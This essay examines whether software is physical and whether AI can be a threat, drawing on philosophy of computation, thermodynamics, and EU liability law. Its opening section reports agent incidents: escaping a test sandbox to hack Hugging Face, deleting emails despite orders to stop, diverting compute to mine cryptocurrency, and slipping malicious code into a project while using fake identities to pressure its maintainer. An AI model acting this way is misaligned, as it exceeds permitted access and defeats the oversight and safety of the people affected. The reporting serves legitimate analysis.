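# Whether software is physical in the sense that matters for agency and threat

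## The dispute and its terms

Arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often become arguments about what software is. One side says that an AI system is only code, mathematics that people write, own and run, and that code cannot threaten anyone. The other side answers that code already moves machines, money and people, so it can also do harm. Both sides accept that computers run on electricity and that people build them. They disagree about whether software is physical, whether it does anything in its own right, and whether a threat requires someone who intends harm.

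The investor Marc Andreessen took the first view in a 2023 manifesto, calling the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "profound category error" (quoted in AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen*, 2023). A category error is the mistake of crediting a thing with a property that nothing of its kind could have, such as weight to a number. Andreessen describes AI as "math – code – computers" that people build, own and control. Fortune (2023) cites his claim in the same text that an AI has no wants or goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

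In 2026 the argument turned to a hack by an AI agent. That July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could exploit known weaknesses in software, and it had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacks. The models ran as "AI agents", which are language models (programs that learn from text to produce text) working in a loop with tools. According to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, an agent escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Headlines said that it had gone rogue. Roberts's *Why AI Isn’t Conscious* reports that the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to an essay that told the story in human terms, replying that agents are "lines of code" and do not want things. A columnist argued similarly in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish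 humanity on their own* (2026), saying that everything people attribute to an AI system comes down to human activity at some level, and that the humans are the ones who need watching.

For the opposing side, a commentary in Fortune (2026) listed three incidents from a three-week period: an agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another kept deleting a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Later that year, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that an agent under test had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and had invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer (Ahmed, 2026, *'Going rogue'*). The maintainer caught the code and refused it. The institute said it had not previously seen such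 risks appear so clearly "without specific prompting".

Sceptics use the same claim about software to support both a call to relax and a call for much tighter control of AI companies. Andreessen is an optimist. Ahmed also wants people to stop talking about models as if they were persons, but he worries that such talk makes the public think agents act autonomously and so hold the people who build them less responsible. He borrows the researcher Kate Crawford's phrase "accountability laundering" for an arrangement in which designer, deployer, client and user can each blame somebody else. Seth wants AI companies to improve their testing and containment massively.

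### The sceptical argument

In steps, the critics' case runs as follows.

1. A threat must come from something physical that acts for itself.
2. An algorithm is abstract, so it is not a physical thing.
3. The only goal an algorithm has is an objective that people supplied.
4. A supplied objective yields no agency: whatever pursues one acts for its suppliers and not for itself.
5. So an AI system is not a threat. Only the people who use it are.

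This reconstruction is tidier than any version of the argument a critic has offered. Its defenders accept different parts of it, and some would reject a step that others rely on.

According to step 1, a system can threaten someone only if it is physical and acts for itself. The list therefore contains two separate arguments that software cannot threaten anyone. The first is that software is abstract, and the second is that it has only borrowed goals. Proving that a running program is physical answers only the first. Both arguments depend on step 1, however, so both fail if it is false.

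The published arguments rely less on the claim that algorithms are abstract than their slogans suggest. Andreessen calls AI "math", but his list also includes computers, which are physical. Seth's "lines of code" could mean a text or what a machine does with it. A New York Times column, which appeared in Spanish as La Nación's *Dejemos de hablar de la IA como si fuera humana* ("Let's stop talking about AI as if it were human"), describes the "secret" messages that the OpenAI agents left for one another as text that some models wrote and other models read and used as prompts. This description usefully corrects talk of conspiracies, but it is still causal, because text that one program produced changed what another program did next.

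Most critics rely mainly on the point that people supply an AI's objective. In Mint's *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient*, a columnist argues that the 700 or so agents in the Hugging Face attack were optimising for a goal people had set, not acting from ambition or loyalty to a collective. The columnist also holds that what engineers call learning is only fitting parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a program's numbers in whichever direction improves a score. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reaches a similar conclusion from theory in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He thinks of computing as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which follows simple instructions and has no desires. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".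 One of his readers asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they do not, a system that works by following simple instructions could still have desires, or at least strongly appear to, and Fortnow's inference needs a further premise.

Others who rely on steps 3 and 4 start from the nature of living things. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, grants algorithms purposes and a degree of autonomy but holds that their goals are "always imposed from outside". The chemist Lee Cronin said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Lee Cronin*) that any intention in a language model comes from its prompter or programmer. The philosopher John Searle, in his 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, based his argument on the claim that machines lack beliefs and desires.

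For step 5, the Los Angeles Times columnist cites Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, who examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as routes to human extinction. The columnist reports that all three require human action. But the RAND researchers wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out", which is a much weaker claim than that AI is no threat.

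Hardly anyone states step 1 explicitly, and several people who accept most of the rest deny it. The BBC Science Focus article *AI becoming sentient is risky, but that's not the big threat* treats present AI as lacking both mind and agency and calls it more dangerous for that reason. In *The 'War Games' Problem*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, a law scholar insists that only humans go rogue, but warns that software with a fixed objective will try every available option unless people specify the limits. The supplied objective, which was supposed to be reassuring, is therefore the reason for concern. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) accepts something like step 1, that current systems pursue only goals people assign to them. But it argues that engineers might deliberately or accidentally build machines that gather their own energy and reproduce, and that such machines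 could do widespread harm with very little intelligence.

### A floodgate, and the words for it

The control system for a reservoir's floodgate is a useful example because nobody is likely to call it a mind. The reservoir has a dam, a floodgate and a motor that raises the gate. A sensor measures the depth of the water, and a small computer reads the sensor and controls the motor. In the first version of the program, an engineer wrote the rule, which is to open the gate when the water passes 3.0 metres.

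Engineers trained the second version instead of writing that number into it. They chose a score that falls whenever water spills over the dam or the gate releases more than necessary. They then ran the program against a simulation of the reservoir, and a training procedure adjusted the program's numbers until the score stopped improving. The trained version also opens the gate at about 3.0 metres on most days, but its rule is spread across the program's numbers, and no single line contains it.

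An *algorithm* is a finite procedure described independently of any machine. "Open the gate when the depth passes 3.0 metres" is an algorithm, and an employee could carry it out with a measuring stick and a crank. A *program* is an algorithm, or a set of learned numbers with the rules for using them, written in a form that a machine can execute. The *running process* consists of the physical events in the machine as it executes the program, such as voltage changes and the current that reaches the gate's motor. The *substrate* is the material system in which a process takes place, such as the silicon circuits in this machine or the living cells in an animal. People use "the AI" for the algorithm, the program and the running process, which makes it easy to confuse them, even though the running process gives off heat and the algorithm, being abstract, does not.

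An *objective function* is the quantity that training adjusts a system to raise or lower. The score in the second version is an objective function. The hand-written version has none because nobody trained it, but the engineer who wrote it had a purpose. "An objective that people supplied" can therefore mean either a formula used in training or an intention in somebody's head, and step 3 of the sceptical argument does not distinguish between them.

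*Agent*, meaning a system that acts, is the troublesome word because rival accounts differ over what acting requires. Hossaini compares two of them. The standard AI textbook counts as an agent anything that "perceives and acts in an environment", so both floodgate programs qualify once they have a sensor and a motor. Systems biology requires a system to capture energy, use it to maintain itself and be able to reproduce, so a bacterium qualifies but neither floodgate program does. Moving from the first account to the second changes the meaning of the word and reveals nothing new about floodgates. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that software is or is not an agent unless its author specifies the account.

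Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would be fatal to humanity, would rather not argue over words like "wants". They write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary". An essayist replies in The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* that the answer matters for prediction. It seems to make no difference for Stockfish, because a spectator will expect the same strong moves either way. It is less clear that the answer makes no difference when predicting how a system will behave in situations where nobody has watched it before.

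A *moral agent* is a being that others can hold answerable for what it does. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it is answerable. A newborn baby, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. The sceptics raise separate worries about each. Roberts reports Seth's fear that talk of agents with lives of their own will bring demands for software rights, which concerns treating programs as moral patients. Roberts himself adds that nobody can imprison a program or hold it financially liable, which concerns moral agency.

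### Three senses of "physically real threat"

Suppose that the sensor fails one dry afternoon and reports 3.2 metres when the water stands at 2.1. The gate opens, and the flood drowns a man who was fishing downstream. Did the hand-written program pose a physically real threat to him? The phrase has three senses:

1. The harm would come through a physical process.
2. The program makes the difference to whether the harm occurs.
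3. The system itself is the source of the harmful aim.

Water killed him, so the harm came through a physical process. The program was also a *difference-maker*, a factor that changes the outcome if it alone is changed. If the engineer had written 3.5 instead of 3.0, the same false reading would have left the gate shut. But neither the program nor the engineer had a harmful aim. A saboteur who reset the threshold to 1.0 metre to flood the valley would have one, and the program would carry it out without being its source.

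Physical harm can also occur without the program making a difference. If an operator stood at the gate with orders to crank it open whenever the sensor passed 3.0, the man would drown even if the program were changed, because the operator would act on the same false reading.

A person can consistently accept that the harm is physical and that the program determined whether it happened, yet deny that the program aimed at it. Many of the critics hold roughly this position. The Los Angeles Times columnist discusses the American bombing of a primary school at the start of the Iran war, which killed as many as 180 people. By the columnist's account, the military relied on AI to identify the school as a target, while Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that humans always make the final decision. The columnist concludes, "AI didn't bomb the school, humans did." The column doesn't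 prove that the officers would have spared the school without the software, but the complaint that they relied on AI and got it tragically wrong has little force unless the software's output affected what they did. Cronin, who puts the chance of doom from artificial general intelligence at zero, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people do have to think about unintended consequences.

This matters for step 5, because "not a threat" sounds like a statement about safety. If a critic shows that the floodgate program has no harmful aim, that does not help the man downstream decide whether to move.

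The Hugging Face case is harder than the floodgate case. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, accepts the word "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, though not in the sense of a model that develops malicious goals of its own. But he does not think the system simply did as it was told, because breaking into somebody else's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Neither man finds malice, but they differ over how much of the aim OpenAI supplied. People set the task, but on Hobbhahn's account nobody intended the break-in as a means to it. The floodgate program cannot use unintended means, because all it can do is raise the gate.

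## What kind of thing software is

Step 2 of the sceptical argument is that an algorithm is abstract and therefore not physical. Most writers on the nature of software accept this. But "software" also means the copy of a program in a machine's memory and the events in the machine while the program runs, and those are harder to call abstract. We can see where the abstract part ends by following one instruction of the hand-written floodgate program to the motor.

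### From source text to the motor

The engineer's rule is one line of source text, the form of a program that people write and read. The line is roughly "if depth > 3.0, open the gate", and it doesn't refer to any particular machine. *Software, Abstraction, and Ontology* (Colburn, 1999) traces a similar line, an instruction to add two numbers, through the layers of translation beneath it. The floodgate rule goes through the same kind of translation. A compiler, a program that translates other programs, breaks the line into smaller steps: copy the depth reading into a register (a tiny store inside the processor), compare it with the threshold, skip ahead if it is not greater, and otherwise send a 1 to the output that controls the gate. These steps depend on the design of a particular processor. An assembler then turns each step into a string of ones and zeros.

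The threshold becomes ones and zeros too. In the usual 32-bit format for decimal numbers, 3.0 is 01000000 01000000 00000000 00000000. The number 3.5 differs only in the eleventh digit, which is a one instead of a zero.

Everything described so far could be written on paper. Then somebody loads the program into the controller's flash memory, where each cell can trap electrons behind a layer of insulation. Trapped electrons make the cell's transistor harder to switch on, so a circuit can read the cell by testing whether current flows. Current counts as a 1 and no current as a 0. In the memory, 3.0 differs from the 3.5 that would have saved the fisherman only in whether one cell holds trapped electrons.

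Colburn stresses that people decide which physical state counts as a one and which as a zero. Abbott's *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions)* likewise includes the bit among four abstractions that define the border between hardware and software. But people settled the convention when they designed the chip, and the electrons stay where they are whether or not anybody is thinking about the convention.

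When the controller runs, the processor reads the instruction and the threshold out of memory as high and low voltages on its wires. A comparison circuit takes in the voltages for the threshold and the depth. If the depth is greater, the processor goes on to the instruction that writes to the output, and a transistor there raises a metal pin to about 3 volts. The pin cannot supply enough current to turn a motor, so its voltage switches on a larger transistor, which connects the motor to the power supply, and the motor raises the gate.

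Colburn concludes that programming a machine means putting its memory into a state that will produce further desired states when that state reaches the circuits. Early programmers did this by hand, flipping a switch on the front panel for each one or zero. He also holds that an abstract procedure cannot cause changes in a physical thing, nor a physical thing in an abstract procedure. The two match because engineers spent decades building compilers and processors that keep them matched. He compares this to the old theory that God set mind and body running in step like two clocks, with the programmer in God's place.

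The sceptic is therefore right that the algorithm doesn't lift the gate. But the separation between algorithm and machine also limits how much reassurance a proof can give. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer started a heated dispute among computer scientists by arguing that a mathematical proof can establish what a program does on an idealised machine but not what a real machine will do. *Mind the Gap* (Wiggershaus 2025), a doctoral thesis on what programs are, recounts the dispute. A proof of the floodgate rule would not have covered a broken sensor. The dam contains a machine, which can fail in ways that mathematics cannot, and calling an AI system "math" obscures this by encouraging people to think of it as orderly and harmless.

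### What the word "software" names

Philosophers disagree about what software is. James Moor, in *Three Myths of Computer Science* (1978), argued that the line between software and hardware reflects what people do with machines, not a division between two kinds of thing. Wiggershaus quotes his example of a factory worker who replaces circuits and thinks of this as giving the computer instructions. Much of the machine may be software to that worker, though the same circuits are hardware to a programmer who works in machine language. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, supports Moor's view, since a program for it was a setting of its switches. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013), Moor also held that every program has some physical form, even if only a piece of paper.

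Suber (1988), in *What is Software?*, went further and concluded that hardware "is also software, but only because everything is." He starts from the idea that software is pattern, but can't find a way to exclude patterns that nobody would call software, such as random noise. He can't require that the pattern be running, or that it run well, because a program in a drawer or one full of errors is still software. And for any string of ones and zeros, a clever enough person could devise a language and a machine that would make it do something interesting.

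Irmak, in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, objects that having a pattern is different from being one, and that a theory that counts the skin of a coral snake as software is no longer about software. The objection is fair but limited. Suber himself says that the use of a pattern depends on the language and machine that somebody supplies for it, and this dependence is what matters for safety. A dirty ashtray may be a program for some machine, but it does not open floodgates, because nobody has built that machine.

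Colburn proposes that software is a "concrete abstraction". Irmak thinks this is a contradiction, because a concrete thing has a place in space and an abstract thing has none. But Colburn writes that the program in memory is concrete and its description in text is abstract. These are two things, so there is no contradiction and no need for a single object that is both concrete and abstract.

Irmak argues that software is an abstract artifact. Like a symphony, it has no location, but people create it at a certain time and it can cease to exist. He reaches this view by ruling out executions, physical copies and source text. Switching off a computer ends an execution of Windows 7 without destroying Windows 7, and breaking a disc destroys only a copy. Software can't be its source text either, since Firefox has one text for Windows and another for Mac.

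The remaining candidate is the algorithm, but Irmak argues that a program cannot be identical with its algorithm because a program can survive changes that an algorithm cannot. Firefox 6.0.2 fixed two bugs in version 6.0.1, and everyone involved regarded it as the same browser. An algorithm is a definite sequence of instructions, so replacing one instruction gives a different algorithm, just as adding 1 to 7 gives a different number and leaves 7 unchanged. Irmak also argues that two programs can share an algorithm. If a programmer at a large company and a student independently write down exactly the same algorithm, the company's program may become expensive and popular while the student's stays on one computer. He concludes that they have written two programs, because a program's identity depends partly on its origin.

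Irmak's argument relies heavily on how people ordinarily talk about software, and he is open about using this method. An opponent could reply that 6.0.1 and 6.0.2 are two programs with one name. Irmak answers by pointing to what engineers and users say, which settles how people count programs but little else. His account also lets a program outlive all its copies, as long as somebody remembers it. His example is NIM, a game that the company Ferranti built a computer to play in 1951. He says it would be gone only if its authors, copies, executions and every memory of it were gone. A program that survives only in someone's memory may well still exist, but it cannot open a gate.

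The point about patches matters in practice, though. Suppose engineers retrain the second floodgate program overnight. The dam's operators will call it the same control software with an update, and Irmak would agree. Yet every number in it may have changed, and the safety test it passed last month was run on a different algorithm.

Duncan (2017) thinks that a choice between abstract and physical is too crude. He defines a program as a specification, which someone must embody in an object that a machine can read. He defines hardware as an artifact whose workings bring about the result of a calculation. These definitions usefully distinguish a bug, where a program fails to meet the requirements people set for it, from a malfunction, where a machine fails to do what the program requires. On the afternoon of the flood, the processor did what the program required. The sensor had malfunctioned,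 and the requirements were poor if they let a single sensor open the gate.

Wiggershaus argues that "program" is an umbrella word for several things, some abstract and some concrete, which people connect when they use a machine to compute. That seems right, and it explains why the debate has lasted so long. The disputants mostly agree about what happens inside the controller, but they disagree about which of these things to call the program. Even Irmak, who denies that software has a location, calls its execution a physical process.

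Step 2 is therefore true of the algorithm but implies nothing about the process in the dam. A sceptic could still ask what makes that process count as running this particular program, but that is different from the objection that the program is abstract.

### The physical cost of erasing a bit

People who want to show that software is physical sometimes turn to thermodynamics. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must give off heat. A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has two possible states, and so an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and ln 2 is about 0.693. Resetting the cell to 0 whatever it held before leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must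 gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that means heat of at least

kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, the limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Erasing a gigabyte at the limit would release about 23 trillionths of a joule. Real chips release thousands of times more, for ordinary reasons such as resistance in their wires.

The quantity is so small that nobody tested the bound directly for half a century. Antoine Bérut and colleagues did so in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (2012). They suspended a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre across in water and used a laser to create two spots where it tended to rest. The spot the bead occupied, left or right, represented the value of a bit. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the spots, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again,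 so the bead ended up on that side wherever it had started. They tracked the bead to work out how much heat each erasure gave off. The average fell as they erased more slowly, and it levelled off at Landauer's value.

The philosopher John Norton argues in *Waiting for Landauer* (2011) that the general proofs of Landauer's bound are unsound. Even if the bound holds, it applies to erasing information, not to computing as such. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer could in principle carry out any computation in reversible steps, without throwing information away, and so avoid this minimum release of heat.

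Landauer's bound gives the argument about software only limited support. It confirms that a bit in a machine is a state of matter, subject to the same laws as a steam engine, but sceptics about AI can accept that. The bound applies equally to a bead in water that is not running any program, and it doesn't depend on what the bits mean. It is more useful to examine the wire to the motor when judging whether the floodgate program is dangerous.

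### A file of learned numbers

The trained version of the floodgate program consists of a file of *weights*, the numbers that training adjusted, and a short program that computes an output from the weights and the sensor reading by multiplying and adding. Large language models have the same two parts on a bigger scale. A model with 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up a 14-gigabyte file, and the code that runs it can be tiny by comparison.

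A file of weights does nothing on its own. Suber notes that a word processor saves the Gettysburg Address on a disk as the same sort of magnetic pattern as a program, though nobody would call the speech software. Weights look like data too, because another program reads them, but they determine much more of what that program does than the text of a speech would. The same multiplication code could control a lawn sprinkler or a floodgate, depending on the weights.

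Some people who work on AI safety conclude that AI isn't software at all, because nobody wrote the numbers that make up a model and nobody can find a fault by reading through them. When a model misbehaves, its developers train it further or change its instructions, which is closer to training a dog than to fixing a bug. There is also often no detailed specification to test the model against.

This contrast is useful, especially for anyone who imagines that an engineer chose each thing a chatbot does, but AI is still software. Running a model means executing code. A programmer could even write all the weights into the code as constants and get the same outputs, and it would be odd if AI became software only then. Traditional software also regularly behaves in ways that its programmers neither wanted nor foresaw.

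A better version of the point is about who programs the machine. *Physical Programmability*, an article on the same subject as a chapter of Wiggershaus's thesis, defines programmability as the degree to which people can reconfigure an automaton's selected operations "in a controlled way". A machine can run a program without being programmable in this sense. The article cites a historical account according to which the British codebreaking machine Colossus carried out a program automatically during the Second World War, but its users couldn't fundamentally change that program. The article raises a related worry about machine learning, where it is unclear that humans fix the machine's operations in advance. The engineers at the dam chose the score and the simulation and can change either, but they can't set the behaviour directly, as they could by replacing 3.0 with 3.5.

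### Programs that cannot leave their machines

All these examples assume that people can move a program from one medium to another. Suber calls this property liftability. People can take the pattern off a disk and put it on punched cards, or into another computer's memory, and it will still work. But not everything that computes can be moved this way. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* (2023) includes DNA soups, immune systems and animal societies among the systems that process information, and lists evolution and self-organisation among the ways their behaviour can take shape.

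Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, described a case in ordinary silicon in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose stored bits determine how its components connect. The task was to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other. He used only a 10-by-10 block of the chip's cells, configured by 1,800 bits. He also left out the clock, the regular pulse that normally lets designers ignore how messily voltages change between steps.

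Thompson evolved the circuit instead of designing it. He began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one into the real chip and scored how well the chip's output separated the tones. A program then bred new strings from the better ones, with occasional random changes, and the process repeated for 5,000 generations. The final circuit separated the tones almost perfectly. To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a fixed value, and he could do this to about two thirds of them without harming the circuit's performance. But some of the remaining cells had no connections that could carry a signal from them to the output. They must have influenced it by some other physical route, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

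Thompson then loaded the best string into a different 10-by-10 block of the same chip. The bits were identical, but the circuit performed about 7 per cent worse. Another 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit also worked properly only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, similar to the range in which it had evolved. So he could copy the program as easily as any other file, but what it did depended partly on the particular piece of silicon it ran on.

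This is a problem for anyone who defines a program as the contents of a file. It is a poor guide to current AI systems, whose makers work hard to get the same results from every chip. The circuit lacks the clean separation of software from hardware that Jaeger uses to distinguish computers from organisms, but that doesn't make it a living thing.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving up the separation between software and hardware. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he points out that making digital chips behave identically takes a great deal of energy and money. A network could instead learn to use the quirks of its own cheap, imprecise, low-power hardware. Its weights would then be useless in any other device, and what it had learned would be lost when the hardware broke. Hinton calls this "mortal computation". Such a machine would have to pass on its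 knowledge by training another machine to imitate its answers. He suggests that mortal computation may be the only way to run a network with a trillion weights on a few watts.

Hinton was mainly interested in saving energy when he wrote that paper. By the following year he had left Google and was warning about the advantages digital models have over brains. Digital models are immortal in his sense, because anyone with the weights can run them again on new machines. Thousands of copies can also study different material at once and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights. People have to share knowledge through language, which he puts at about a hundred bits a sentence, whereas copies of a large model can exchange changes to billions or trillions of numbers. In his lecture *Two Paths to Intelligence* (2023), Hinton argued that this could make digital intelligence better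 than the biological kind. Separability makes software look insubstantial, but it worries Hinton because it also lets software spread, survive and learn through many copies at once.

He is clearly right that copying matters. The advantage in learning is narrower, because it requires copies that are still updating their weights together, and most deployed models keep their weights fixed while they answer users. Separability also helps people working on AI safety, who can test an exact copy in isolation or go back to an earlier version. They could do neither with a mortal computer. But a thief could not copy a mortal computer and send it to someone else, and shutting down the one machine that holds it would be enough to stop it.

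### Software before the law

Courts and officials have had to decide what software is before philosophers settled the question. Colburn describes an American author who wanted to export a book on cryptography in the 1990s. The government did not object to the printed text of the encryption programs in the book, which counted as free speech. It forbade him to include a floppy disk with the same programs, because on a disk they counted as part of a potentially dangerous mechanism. Copyright raised a similar difficulty. When an American commission recommended it for programs in the late 1970s, one member, the novelist John Hersey, dissented. Wiggershaus reports his complaint that copyright would for the first time cover a means of communicating with machines and not with human minds.

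Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the European Union's law on liability for defective products, counts software as a product, alongside electricity. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, mention AI systems and describe software as "capable of causing damage through its execution". Software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or reaches its user over a network. Information does not count as a product, and the recitals give "the mere source code of software" as an example. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

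Member states must put these rules into national law by 9 December 2026. The rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date, while the previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products. Under the new rules, if a company sold the floodgate controller with defective software, the fisherman's family could claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. They would still have to prove the defect and its link to his death, though courts may presume these in some circumstances. If the engineer had only printed the program in a journal, the family would have no such claim over the printed page.

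Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect came from a software update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. In effect, the rule treats the product as the same one after its algorithm changes, which matches Irmak's view, and makes the manufacturer responsible for the changes.

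None of this proves anything about metaphysics, because the lawmakers wanted injured people to get compensation and could have classified software in whatever way served that aim. But they found it natural to separate a text from what happens when a machine executes it, and to attach liability for damage to the second. A file of weights that a company publishes without code to run it is harder to classify. People can't read it as they read source code, and it does nothing until somebody supplies a program. The directive does not mention weights, so courts may have to decide whether such a file is information or a product.

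## Whether running a program is a physical fact

The voltages in the floodgate controller and the current that turns the motor are physical. It is less obvious that "the controller is running the floodgate program" states a physical fact, because it relates the machine to a procedure that could also exist on paper. Philosophers call this relation *implementation*. Some of them hold that it is *observer-relative*, meaning that it holds only because someone interprets or uses the machine in a certain way. If they are right, the sceptic has a stronger claim than step 2, because the program would be something people see in the dam's electrical activity, as they see a face in the Moon.

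### How a boulder comes to run a program

In the simplest account of implementation, someone pairs the physical states that a system passes through with the states of a computation. The only requirement for the system to implement the computation is that if the computation's rule leads from state s1 to state s2, any physical state paired with s1 must lead to a physical state paired with s2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces this *simple mapping account* to papers that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s.

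For the controller this seems about right. But the account doesn't limit which physical states may be grouped together, and Putnam later used this to argue against the account. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton, an idealised machine with a fixed number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose that the dam has a warning beacon whose program switches between two states, ON and OFF, every second, and that a boulder lies on the bank nearby. Putnam's argument then goes as follows.

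1. Pick any seven seconds. The beacon's program goes ON, OFF, ON, OFF, ON, OFF, ON.
2. The boulder is never in exactly the same physical state twice in that time, because its atoms keep moving and light, heat and gravity keep reaching it from outside. Call the states it passes through in successive seconds r1 to r7.
3. Define "boulder-ON" as being in r1, r3, r5 or r7, and "boulder-OFF" as being in r2, r4 or r6.
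4. The boulder now alternates between boulder-ON and boulder-OFF, in step with the program. By the simple mapping account, it is running the beacon's program.
5. Nothing here depends on the beacon or the boulder. A longer program only needs more slices of time and longer lists, so any object runs any such program.

The beacon's program has no inputs or outputs. Putnam reached a weaker conclusion for automata that have them. An object implements such an automaton only if it turns the right physical inputs into the right physical outputs, but if it does, it also implements every other automaton that would produce the same input-output pairs. So even if Putnam is right, the boulder doesn't run the floodgate program, because it has no sensor and doesn't drive a motor. His argument casts doubt on claims about what happens between the sensor and the motor, but not on the claim that the gate opens.

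Ian Hinckfuss similarly imagined a pail of water with so much microscopic activity that, by chance, it briefly runs a human being's program. John Searle gave the best-known version of the idea in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in its molecules' movements has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program.

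If that is so, a buyer learns nothing from being told that a machine is running WordStar, since the shop's wall is running it too. The distinctions computer science draws between more and less powerful machines, and between faster and slower algorithms, would also be in doubt.

### What the boulder lacks

Jack Copeland objected in 1996 that Putnam's mappings are made after the fact. Somebody works out what the beacon's program will do, then divides up the boulder's history to fit. In a real case, an engineer fixes the mapping first and can then use the machine to find out something she didn't already know. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a related objection about computational effort in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If somebody claims that a waterfall plays chess, given the right way of reading moves off the water, he can try writing a chess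 program that consults the waterfall. If the program would be no longer or slower without the waterfall, then the waterfall contributes nothing to playing chess.

David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), required the mapping to hold also for states and inputs that did not occur. An engineer can put the beacon's circuit into ON at any moment, and it will go to OFF a second later. But if a passer-by had poured cold water over the boulder in the third second, it would have entered a state on neither of Putnam's lists.

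He found that this wasn't enough. Suppose the boulder contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably moves into a new state each second, and a dial, meaning any part that can be set to one of many positions and stays there. Someone can let each dial position stand for a different possible run of a program and define the states accordingly. The right transitions then hold even for runs that never happened. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to AI consciousness, attributes the problem to the freedom to partition states arbitrarily, including by joining unrelated ones with "or".

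Chalmers's remedy was to divide a program's state into parts, such as the individual binary digits in a computer's memory, and require each to correspond to a separate part of the machine, instead of giving the whole system a single label. The controller compares a 32-digit depth with a 32-digit threshold, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, or about 18 billion billion. A boulder that implemented the comparison would need 64 separate parts that interact to give the right answer for every combination. Engineers designed the controller to have such parts, but there is no reason to expect them in a boulder.

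Chalmers accepts that a boulder runs some very simple computations. Many people find this too generous, but it is harmless because, on his account, different objects run different programs. His account also weakens an argument that J. Mark Bishop, a critic of machine consciousness, calls "Dancing with Pixies". *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) restates the argument that if running the right program were enough for experience, and any object can count as running any program, then rocks and rivers would have experiences. Bishop and Nasuto consider this conclusion absurd and take it to refute the idea that computation is enough for consciousness. But the argument needs boulders to run the relevant programs, and on Chalmers's account they don't.

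The freedom to define states has since caused trouble in research on neural networks. To test whether a network runs a certain algorithm, researchers match the algorithm's variables to patterns of activity in the network. They then alter those patterns and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proves that if the matching can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly mild assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. In one experiment, language models with random weights passed perfectly even though they could not do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats this as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's, because it works even under the causal tests that many philosophers expected to block his.

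So an engineer who says the trained floodgate program "really" compares the depth with a threshold should also say how complicated a matching she allowed between the algorithm and the program. Even if the program opened the gate at 3.0 metres in testing, her expectations for an untested flood depend on which algorithm she attributes to it. But the result doesn't make the program's outputs a matter of interpretation, since a network with random weights still fails at the task.

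Gualtiero Piccinini, an author of the encyclopedia's entry, explains computation in terms of mechanisms instead of mappings. On his *mechanistic account*, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions. The system's function is to process "vehicles", such as voltages, by a rule that depends only on differences between them and not on what they are made of. A boulder does not compute because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts do have functions, but it does not compute either, because digestion depends on the chemistry of the food.

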